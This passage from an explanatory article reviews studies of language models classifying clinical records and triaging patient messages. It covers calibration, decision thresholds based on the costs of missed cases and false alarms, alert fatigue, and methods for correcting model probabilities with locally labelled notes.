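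The same problem limits the calibration results. On the test reports, BERT's probabilities were clearly more reliable than those of the general-purpose models, whose prompts included solved examples in this part of the study. BERT models with at least six layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03, compared with 0.09 for Qwen, 0.14 for Llama and 0.19 for Gemma. If errors were much rarer than in the test reports, however, a larger share of BERT's confident flags would be wrong, and the hospital would have to recalibrate the probabilities. The general-purpose models' ratings of their own confidence were of little use, because they were 4 or 5 out of 5 for more than 99% of the reports.

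### Predicting deaths and discharges

Hospitals also want to classify patients by what will happen to them. Labels for this are easy to get because the record eventually shows who died or was readmitted. *ClinicalBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) compared language models with older methods that learn from such outcomes. The models received each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures and drugs. These came from hospital codes, which the team turned into words for the language models, so the test involved no clinical notes.

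Meditron-7B predicted deaths in the MIMIC-III hospital database with an F1 of 0.21, the same as predicting death for every patient would score. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.66. Even when trained on only 5% of the available cases, the older methods generally scored higher than the language models.

Meditron's probabilities were better than its answers and ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, though XGBoost did much better at 0.96. A higher decision threshold might have made Meditron's predictions considerably more useful. Chen and colleagues' main results don't include that adjustment, which would require some labelled cases.

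Meditron-70B did better and nearly matched XGBoost at predicting deaths on the newer MIMIC-IV database, with an F1 of 0.479 against 0.482. On MIMIC-III, it trailed by 0.43 to 0.64. Both results fit the paper's conclusion that language models can't beat traditional methods, but the size of the gap depends on the data. Chen and colleagues did not test Llama 2, so their results don't show whether Meditron's medical training helped.

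Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, found a similar gap with two older OpenAI models. The task was to predict from structured records whether patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. Decision trees trained on local data had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 without solved examples.

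The trees' probabilities were also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.13 against GPT-4's 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. It can mislead when the outcome is rare, because a model can get a low score by giving nearly everyone a low probability. In a second task, predicting transfers to intensive care, GPT-3.5 had a Brier score of 0.06 against GPT-4's 0.22, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance.

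### When the notes change

Trained classifiers do best on text like their training data. In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) trained BERT-type models to assign each line of a note to a section, such as "allergies" or "family history". They trained the models on MedSecId, a set of 2,002 labelled hospital notes of several kinds, and then tested them on 100 obstetric notes from a different source.

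| Weighted F1 | MedSecId notes | Obstetric notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| GatorTron, trained | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| BiomedBERT with sequence layer, trained | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Weighted F1 counts common sections more heavily than rare ones. The sequence layer, which BiomedBERT has in this table, learns which sections tend to follow each other. On the obstetric notes, BiomedBERT was the best of the trained models, but it went from well ahead of Llama 3.3 70B to 20 points behind.

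Part of Llama's lead comes from the design of the test. Its own score rose by 22 points on the obstetric notes, and a loss of skill in the trained models can't explain that. Karacan and colleagues attribute some of the rise to the shorter list of sections, 28 instead of 51. Llama received the right list in its prompt each time, while the trained models could only choose from the 51 sections they had learned. The team left out the specifically obstetric sections when testing the trained models, which made the comparison less unfair to those models. Llama's prompt also contained a short example of the output format, but no note with the answers filled in.

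The prompted models sometimes invented section labels. Mistral 7B did so for 18% of the obstetric lines, using labels such as "substance-abuse" for text that belonged under social history. Llama 3.3 70B did so for only 5 of 5,352 lines, so correcting its invented labels made almost no difference.

Medical pretraining may have reduced the drop in the trained models' scores. GatorTron, which was pretrained on hospital notes, research articles and Wikipedia, scored 14 points higher than ordinary BERT on the obstetric notes, although the two had been almost level on MedSecId. BioBERT and BiomedBERT, which were pretrained on research articles, scored only one or two points higher than BERT. GatorTron is also a larger model, so its pretraining may not be the only reason for its lead. With the sequence layer added, that lead shrank to three points.

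A classifier trained elsewhere is therefore riskier for a hospital than one trained on the hospital's own notes. Even a local classifier may get worse when another department starts using it or staff adopt a new note template. A prompted model is easier to adapt because the hospital can edit the list of categories, but somebody still has to check the new labels. Karacan and colleagues did not train any model on obstetric notes, so it is unclear how many labelled notes would have restored the trained models' lead.

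### Current commercial models

Reports in November 2026 that general-purpose AI beats dedicated medical tools concern question answering, not classification. They are based on *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, the study used 500 exam-style questions, 500 tasks that measured agreement with physicians' judgement, and 100 questions that clinicians had asked at work. Gemini answered 97.4% of the exam questions correctly, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools for looking up medical evidence, answered about 89%.

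*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports the opposite of what Vishwanath's team found on clinicians' questions, with physicians rating OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Its questions came from OpenEvidence, while Vishwanath's team took theirs from a hospital-style business version of ChatGPT. In each study, the kind of system whose users had supplied the questions did better. Neither study tested models on sorting patients' notes into categories.

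*Open AI Models Match Commercial LLMs on Notes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* study of chronic conditions that is much closer to hospital classification. The researchers used 46 models, none of them medical-domain models, to label 380 notes from two US institutions for 29 conditions. The best open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, had F1 scores above 70% and matched commercial models from the GPT and Claude families. A hospital that has to keep its data in-house may therefore lose little accuracy by using an open model, at least compared with commercial models of that generation.

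In that study, newer and larger models improved more in precision than in recall. A hospital using them would have fewer false diagnoses on the list but nearly as many missed ones. GPT-5 mini had the same weakness in Zhang and Beheshti's test of faulty notes.

The most recent commercial models with published results on a clinical classification task are ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from late 2025. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 234 cases in which Turkish courts had asked a medical board whether an adult needed a guardian. The models received a summary of each case and the text of the law, without solved examples, and chose one of five outcomes.

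Gemini agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, the highest rate of the three models, although the differences between them could be due to chance. Assigning every case to Article 405 of the Turkish Civil Code, which covers full guardianship for mental illness or disability, would have matched the board in 65.8% of cases. The models correctly classified more than 90% of the people who needed no guardian, but only about 30% of the 27 cases under Article 408, which lets people who can't manage their affairs because of old age, disability or serious illness ask for a guardian themselves. They assigned most of the other Article 408 cases to Article 405.

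This mistake was hard to avoid because Article 408 depends on the person's own request, which the summaries didn't mention. The researchers left it out because the court files didn't consistently record whether there had been one. Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities a person still had. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A hospital would face the same difficulty whenever a category depends on a fact missing from its notes.

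When the researchers repeated all 234 cases about a month later, Gemini gave the same answer in 97% of them and the other two models in 94%, so agreement among repeated answers would have suggested more confidence than the accuracy justified. The study's calibration figures describe statistical models that the researchers fitted to the answers afterwards. They did not ask the language models for probabilities.

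Specialists had prepared the summaries from complete case files, so the models did not face copied text, abbreviations or contradictory notes. They might be less accurate overall on raw records. Even with this help, the models' most common error on Article 408 was serious. They recommended full guardianship for people whose situation called for a measure those people could request themselves.

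## When a missed patient costs more than a false alarm

When a clinic sorts patients' messages by urgency, the harm an error can do depends on its direction, as it did in the guardianship cases. If a nurse opens a routine message too early, the clinic loses a few minutes, but if a message about chest pain waits two days behind requests for repeat prescriptions, the patient may die. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

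### Sorting messages by urgency

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested six general-purpose models on 300 messages that patients had sent to a medical advice website. The models had to assign each message to self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours ("urgent"), or emergency care. The set contained 26 emergencies and 37 urgent messages.

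Without solved examples in the prompt, the models' macro-F1 ranged from 0.26 to 0.39. Zhou and Li reported sensitivity only for prompts with four or twelve solved examples, so these figures for their four best models are not zero-shot:

| Model (solved examples) | Emergencies labelled as emergencies | Emergencies and urgent messages given either of those labels | All messages labelled correctly |
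|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (12) | 62% | 98% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (12) | 65% | 87% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B (4) | 58% | 94% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (12) | 42% | 87% | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the published comparisons between pairs of models. GPT-4o mini has the lowest accuracy in the table, and a program that labelled every message "self-care" would be more accurate, at 48%. But that program would miss all 63 emergency and urgent messages, while GPT-4o mini gave only one of them a lower label than "urgent". About 160 of its roughly 180 errors were over-triage. The models were prompted to choose the higher-risk label when in doubt, which encouraged these errors.

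This caution makes the "urgent" label hard to act on. When two models agreed that a message was urgent, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

None of the four models gave an emergency one of the two lowest labels. But there were only 26 emergencies, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as 13%. The reference labels may also be wrong, because two researchers set them without a clinician's review. For example, they decided that someone with three past heart attacks who felt chest tightness and breathlessness when lying down could wait 24 to 48 hours, though a doctor might well call that an emergency.

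*Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, by Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues, used stronger labels and gave the models no solved examples. Five neurologists judged whether 503 real messages to an epilepsy clinic were urgent. Measured against the majority's judgement, GPT-5 had 98% sensitivity and 79% specificity. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model run on the hospital's own computers, had 57% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

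If 50 of 1,000 messages were urgent, GPT-5 would miss one and raise about 200 false alarms. GPT-OSS would miss 21 or 22 and raise about 48. A hospital that has to keep its data in-house can still miss fewer urgent messages than GPT-OSS would. On the 384 messages where all five neurologists agreed, the open model Llama 4 Scout found every urgent message and had a specificity of 94%.

Only 13 of those 384 messages were urgent, which is too few to justify Moura Junior and colleagues' conclusion that their results support safe deployment. A model that found all 13 could still have a true sensitivity of only 75%.

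### The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming result. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). All 64 responses came from just four case descriptions.

The team wrote 30 invented scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results and one without. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses. Emergency care was the single correct answer for only four descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

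Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one reply, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but played it down, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". It under-triaged ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32 responses. In a separate test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged none of 128 responses. Over all six conditions, the rate would be 33 of 192, or 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the team chose.

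ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by advising a routine visit. When it erred, it tended to rate the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high. Making it more cautious might catch more of the asthma attacks, but it would also send more people to a doctor who don't need one.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergencies to six other general-purpose models. They used one variant of each description and changed the wording and the form of the answer:

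| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models sorted the free-text replies into the four levels and placed every under-triaged reply at "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these replies told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. Such advice doesn't fit a single label, so part of the under-triage came from the scoring. A physician who reviewed some of the replies also disagreed that the asthma cases needed emergency care.

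Free text does not always make the results look worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a different asthma patient to the emergency department in all 25 free-text replies and in none of the 25 replies that had to be a single letter. The team could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so its 33 errors still count. On the exact variants the other models received, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of four cases.

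More recent models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk breathing problems in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. By contrast, in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (2026), three models recognised every urgent case, and most of their errors with patients on combined treatment were over-triage.

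These cases were all invented, and real patients seem harder to sort. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), the best of seven models gave the same urgency level as the emergency physicians for 61.7% of 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki.

### The threshold rule

Whether a hospital should prefer GPT-5's errors or GPT-OSS's depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Pauker and Kassirer turned this comparison into a rule in 1980. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses that rule to judge language models.

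Suppose a message has the probability p of being urgent. If it is, flagging it brings a benefit, because the patient gets help in time. If it isn't, flagging it does some harm, such as wasting a nurse's time. On average, flagging is worthwhile if

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here, harm means the harm of acting when no action is needed, and benefit means the benefit of acting when it is. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the harm is 1 and the benefit is 20, so the threshold p* is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A nurse should therefore read a message with a 10% chance of being urgent, even though it is probably routine.

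A model that outputs its more probable label uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 9.1%, and if it is 100 times as bad, 1.0%. Because these thresholds are low, a hospital needs to know whether the model's low probabilities are accurate, for example whether about 5% of patients given a probability of 5% actually have the condition. It may have to correct the probabilities before applying a threshold.

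A test set cannot show how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that is a value judgement. A clinic can start by asking its staff how many routine messages they would be willing to read to find one more urgent message. If they say 20, they consider a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Patients may give a different answer from staff.

Some health systems already accept lower test scores to avoid missing patients. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a message-sorting tool at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group. The tool was designed to prioritize timely intervention, even though this lowered its scores on conventional measures.

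### Two models with the same balanced accuracy

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, and 5% of them are true cases. It can choose between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 65% |
| Specificity | 65% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 84% |
| Missed cases (of 500) | 75 | 175 |
| False alarms (of 9,500) | 3,325 | 1,425 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 4,075 | 3,175 |
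| Total cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms | 4,825 | 4,925 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 false alarms | 7,075 | 10,175 |

Balanced accuracy does not distinguish between the two models, and B has much higher accuracy. But A finds 100 more patients than B and raises 1,900 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra patient. A is therefore the better choice if missing one patient is worse than raising 19 false alarms.

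The hospital could also do without a model. Flagging nothing misses all 500 cases, and flagging everything raises 9,500 false alarms. Comparing the costs gives a range for each choice:

- **Below about 4 false alarms per miss:** flag nothing.
- **From about 4 to 19:** use model B.
- **From 19 to about 82:** use model A.
- **Above about 82:** have someone read every note.

These limits move with prevalence. In general, A becomes the better choice when the cost ratio exceeds

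[(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (specificity of B − specificity of A) / (sensitivity of A − sensitivity of B)

The second fraction is 0.20/0.20 = 1 here, so the limit depends only on the prevalence. It would fall from 19 to 4 if 20% of the notes were true cases, and rise to 99 if 1% were. Two departments that agree on how bad a miss is may therefore need different models if their prevalence differs.

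For the epilepsy messages, if 5% are urgent, the same formula shows that GPT-5 is a better choice than GPT-OSS once a miss is more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is lower here because GPT-5 is 41 points more sensitive than GPT-OSS and 16 points less specific. In detecting errors in notes, MedGemma and UltraMedical resembled model B more than their general-purpose counterparts did.

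### Alert fatigue

Model A's advantage depends on staff acting on every flag. Model A flags 3,750 notes, but only 425 of those flags, about one in nine, are correct. Model B flags 1,750 notes, 325 of them correctly. At two minutes per note, staff would need 125 hours to read the notes flagged by A and 58 hours to read those flagged by B.

Alert fatigue can cancel A's advantage. If clinicians respond to all 325 of B's correct flags but to fewer than 76% of A's 425, they reach fewer patients with A than with B, despite A's higher sensitivity. Each false alarm also does more harm as the number of false alarms grows. One extra flag on a quiet morning does almost no harm, but the hundredth in a busy clinic may delay the reply to someone who is seriously ill.

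Over-triage can also harm patients in emergency departments. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026), over-triage diverts scarce resources to people who need them less and can worsen crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

The best evidence on the number of alerts comes from *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged 165 of the messages (8.2%) to describe a hazard. The team tested fixed rules, trained classifiers, and the general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone and in many combinations.

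No combination reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity, the standard the team had set for use without a physician. The best-balanced single tool reached 59% on each. Two arrangements did reach a sensitivity of at least 80%, on the condition that clinicians read every flagged message:

| Per 1,000 messages | Messages to read | Hazards found | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-sensitivity screen | 729 | about 70 | 12 |
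| Review based on disagreement between tools | 878 | about 77 | 5 |
| No tool, clinicians read everything | 1,000 | about 82 | 0 |

The screen reduces clinicians' reading by 27%, and about one in ten of its flags is correct. The disagreement method finds seven more hazards but adds 149 messages to the reading, or about 20 false alarms for each extra hazard. Reading the remaining 122 messages would find the last five hazards, with about 23 false alarms for each. A clinic that considers a miss more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore do best to read every message and use neither tool. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion, since about 4% of those 122 messages describe a hazard and a clinic with a threshold below 4% should read them.

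These were short messages from a group with unusually high use of emergency departments. Messages to a specialist clinic may be easier to sort, and GPT-5 did far better on the epilepsy messages. But Basu's team used newer models and many more hazards, so their poor results are hard to dismiss.

A clinic can sort its inbox from most to least urgent instead of flagging each message yes or no. Staff then work down the list for as long as they have time. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to do this. These models scored 15 and 16 points higher on measures of inbox sorting than models of the same size without that training. Sorting removes the excess alerts, but an urgent message ranked near the bottom will still wait, and training the models takes examples that a hospital may not have.

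Clinicians can also miss errors in the output they review. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which physicians often failed to notice when a language model gave them wrong answers.

### Telling a model what errors cost

A hospital might simply state in the prompt how many times worse a missed patient is than a false alarm. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works with four open general-purpose models: Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

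The data came from the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, a public collection of 768 women's records. Each record has eight values, including age, blood sugar and body mass index, and a label showing whether the woman had diabetes or developed it within five years. The team wrote the values as a short text and asked for the risk of diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. The prompts contained no solved examples.

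The team added a sentence on costs, phrased in three ways. The original phrasing gives the cost of a false negative as a multiple of the cost of a false positive and explains both terms. The second leaves out the technical terms, and the third reads "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert." They used 11 cost ratios, ranging from 20:1 (a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm) through 1:1 to 1:20 (the reverse).

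Without any sentence on costs, all four models leaned towards HIGH:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 49% |

Every model therefore has a built-in balance between the two errors, even if nobody chose it. Even telling the models that both errors were equally serious moved all four towards LOW. That could be a sensible response if their default gives more weight to misses than to false alarms.

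The models did contain the information they needed. The team recorded the numbers each model computes while processing a prompt (its internal states) and looked for a pattern that separated women with diabetes from the others. The best pattern in each model had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as good as conventional classifiers on these data. The team could also tell from the internal states which error the prompt had described as worse, but this is less impressive because in the early layers it can be detected from the wording alone.

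To find out whether the models used this information correctly, the team measured how strongly each one favoured HIGH for a given patient:

z = log [P(HIGH) / P(LOW)]

The **mirror test** checks whether z moves in the right direction as the cost ratio changes. It should rise when the cost of a miss goes from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and fall when the cost of a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times that of a miss. A model passes if z moves the right way for most patients in both cases. The test catches models that react to the size of the number but ignore which error it belongs to.

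The **coherence test** checks the ratios in between. For each patient, the team put the five ratios on each side in order and calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if z always moves the right way and −1 if it always moves the wrong way. Five ratios make ten pairs, so nine pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order give a τ of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A response is correct only if τ is positive on both sides.

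Of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing, only two responded correctly on both tests. They were the two larger models with the original phrasing. These are their mirror test results, with three of the failures:

| Model and phrasing | Change in z when a miss becomes costlier (should be positive) | Change in z when a false alarm becomes costlier (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 |
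| Qwen 2.5 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "missed diagnosis" | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, "missed diagnosis" | −1.45 | +0.08 |

The small Qwen model became more likely to answer HIGH as the stated cost grew, even when it was the cost of a false alarm. With the "missed diagnosis" phrasing, the larger Qwen model became more likely to answer LOW as the stated cost of a miss grew, for all but 2 of the 768 women. A hospital that used this phrasing to protect patients would have made the model less likely to flag them.

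The count of two depends partly on which ratios the team compared. When the larger cost was 10 instead of 20, five of the 12 combinations passed the mirror test: Llama 3.1 70B with all three phrasings, the larger Qwen model with the original phrasing, and the smaller Qwen model with the second. The smaller Qwen model barely passed, because its average z fell slightly when the cost of a miss increased, although most patients' values rose.

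A model can also pass without adjusting by the right amount, which Liu and colleagues did not test. Under the threshold rule, raising the ratio from 2 to 20 should lower the threshold from 33% to 4.8%. If z followed the patient's risk exactly, it would rise by log 10, or about 2.3. In the two successful combinations, it rose by 0.71 and 0.46. A model's z need not be on the same scale as the risk, but the comparison suggests that even these responses were too weak.

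Llama 3.1 70B's internal states suggest a reason. Between 68% and 94% of the internal response to a larger cost was the same whether the cost was for a missed patient or a false alarm. The internal states evidently reflected the larger number but only weakly linked it to the error in question. This is only a correlation, because the team did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers would change.

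Liu and colleagues tested no medical-domain model, so it is unknown whether medical training helps a model weigh missed patients against false alarms. Each record was a list of eight values in a fixed order, not a clinical note, so the models never had to find the relevant line in pages of copied text. All four models date from 2024 and had to answer in one word. Newer models that reason before answering may weigh the two errors better.

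With models like these, a hospital has more control if it leaves the costs out of the prompt, takes the probability the model assigns to HIGH and applies the threshold itself. The cost ratio then changes only the threshold, and rephrasing a sentence can't reverse the ratio's effect.

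## Correcting probabilities and checking a model before use

A decision threshold of 4.8% works as intended only if the model's probabilities are accurate around that value. Zero-shot models often get them wrong because the prompt doesn't include how common a condition is in a particular hospital. The hospital can correct the probabilities using notes its clinicians have labelled. The 2026 study *MedJev*, from the University of California, Los Angeles, measured how much this helps.

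### MedJev's probabilities before and after correction

MedJev is a 9-billion-parameter model that answers without writing text. It receives a patient's record, a question and the permitted answers, and turns its scores for the option letters into probabilities. Its developers call it a "System-One" model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. They started from OpenJev, a version of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned to answer this way, and trained it further on hospital notes from MIMIC-IV. MedJev takes about two seconds per record and runs on a laptop, so patients' data can stay in the hospital.

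The team tested MedJev on four sets of exam questions and diagnostic cases, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.03 and 0.07. It also tested MedJev on six tasks with patients from the MIMIC-IV databases. The input was a structured list of details such as age, test results and drugs, so these tasks did not involve classifying clinical notes. Five were yes-or-no questions:

| Outcome to predict | Patients with the outcome | AUROC | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, corrected |
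|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Admission, predicted on arrival at the emergency department | 37.9% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In the sixth task, MedJev chose among six ways an emergency visit could end. Its ECE was 0.14 before correction and 0.08 after.

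MedJev ranked patients by their risk of death very well, but the probabilities it gave were far too high. They averaged 31.2%, while 2.6% of the patients died. The difference of 28.6 percentage points equals the ECE, which means that MedJev overestimated the risk across the whole range. In the table, calibration gets worse as the outcome gets rarer, as one would expect from a model that has no information about how common each outcome is.

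The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, was less well calibrated on all five yes-or-no tasks, with an ECE of 0.43 for deaths. It ranked patients slightly worse on three tasks and slightly better on the two about admission.

A low ECE alone would have been a poor reason to choose a model. The small Qwen3.5-2B had an ECE of 0.02 for deaths, far lower than MedJev's before correction, but its AUROC was 0.71. Like the Brier score, ECE can be misleadingly low when the outcome is rare.

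In the paper's detailed results, correction with 50 labelled patients left the ECE for deaths at about 0.03, which is larger than the death rate itself. A random sample of 50 admissions contains one death on average and often none, which is very little to base a correction on. With 200 patients, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no tasks. The paper's summary gives the impression that 50 to 200 patients are enough to reduce the ECE for deaths to 0.007, but that figure must come from a larger set.

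MedJev's AUROC of 0.93 for deaths also calls for some caution. The paper does not state whether the MIMIC-IV notes used in training excluded the test patients. If they didn't, MedJev may have been trained on notes that described how some of those patients' stays ended. This can't explain most of the result, since Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.90 without that training. XGBoost also reached 0.90, but it was trained on at most 1,000 labelled admissions, including only about 22 deaths.

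### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Both correction methods leave the model unchanged and adjust only its output. They work with the logit of a probability, which is the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns a logit back into a probability. Platt scaling, which the team used for the yes-or-no tasks, replaces each probability p with

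p' = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b)

The hospital runs the model on labelled notes and finds the values of a and b that make the correct labels most probable. The value of b raises every probability if it is positive and lowers every probability if it is negative. An a between 0 and 1 moves extreme probabilities towards 0.5, which helps if the model is overconfident in both directions.

Suppose a model gives a group of 1,000 messages a 2% probability of being urgent, but 80 of them (8%) are. If the clinic considers a missed urgent message 20 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 4.8%, so it flags none of these messages and misses all 80. With a = 1 and b = 1.45, the correction works as follows:

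1. The logit of 2% is log(0.02/0.98) = −3.89.
2. Adding 1.45 gives −2.44.
3. The sigmoid of −2.44 is 0.08, or 8%.

The corrected probability is above the threshold, so staff now read all 1,000 messages and find the 80 urgent ones. The clinic could get the same result by lowering the threshold to 1.2% instead of correcting the probabilities. But it would only know to choose 1.2% after measuring how far off the model's probabilities were.

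Temperature scaling divides every label's score by a single adjustable number, the temperature T, before converting the scores into probabilities. With two labels, this is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. A temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 95% to 81%, raises 5% to 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

Temperature scaling suits a model that is equally overconfident about both answers, but it can't properly correct a model that underestimates only one of them. A temperature of about 1.6 would also raise the 2% in the example to 8%, but it would lower 98% to 92% even if 98% had been right.

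### Why the correction needs local notes

A hospital needs labelled notes to find a and b, because their values depend on how the model's probabilities compare with the true labels. The number of true cases among those notes matters more than the total number of notes. If 200 notes contain ten cases, chance can make the corrected odds about twice as high or half as high as they should be. With 100 cases, the error is more likely to be within about 20%.

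Neither method improves the ranking of patients, because the correction keeps their notes in the same order when a is positive. For example, if the model gives an urgent message and a routine one the same probability of 2%, the correction raises both to 8%.

A hospital with enough labels may do better to train its own classifier. In the *MedJev* study, XGBoost ranked patients as well as MedJev after training on about 100 labelled visits for admission at two hours, and about 200 for admission on arrival. For readmission, it needed about 1,000. For deaths, it still ranked patients less well than MedJev with 1,000.

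A correction can also become wrong when prevalence changes. If the cases and non-cases still look the same and only their proportions differ, a simple formula updates the probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

In Warr and colleagues' PET/CT test, 74% of the reports contained an error. If only 5% of reports in daily use contained one, the formula would reduce a well-calibrated 90% probability of an error to 14%.

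The formula fails if the notes change. For example, a new template that lists every symptom a patient denies could make the model more likely to report those symptoms, and the hospital would have to refit a and b with newly labelled notes. Even similar material can need a different correction. When the UCLA team fitted a temperature to one set of exam questions and applied it to diagnostic cases, ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.11.

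### Confidence stated as a number

Many commercial services don't reveal token scores, so a hospital may have to prompt the model to rate its confidence. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six commercial models and 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then received its answer back and rated its confidence in it from 0 to 100.

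| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. Average ECE also varied by specialty, from 0.04 for questions about skin to 0.14 for social and preventive medicine, so one correction for a whole hospital may not fit every department. Some of these values are probably too high, because with only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few hundredths by chance.

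Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether even the best-calibrated models' ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. In Bentegeac and colleagues' earlier tests, token probabilities separated them better than stated confidence did in all nine models.

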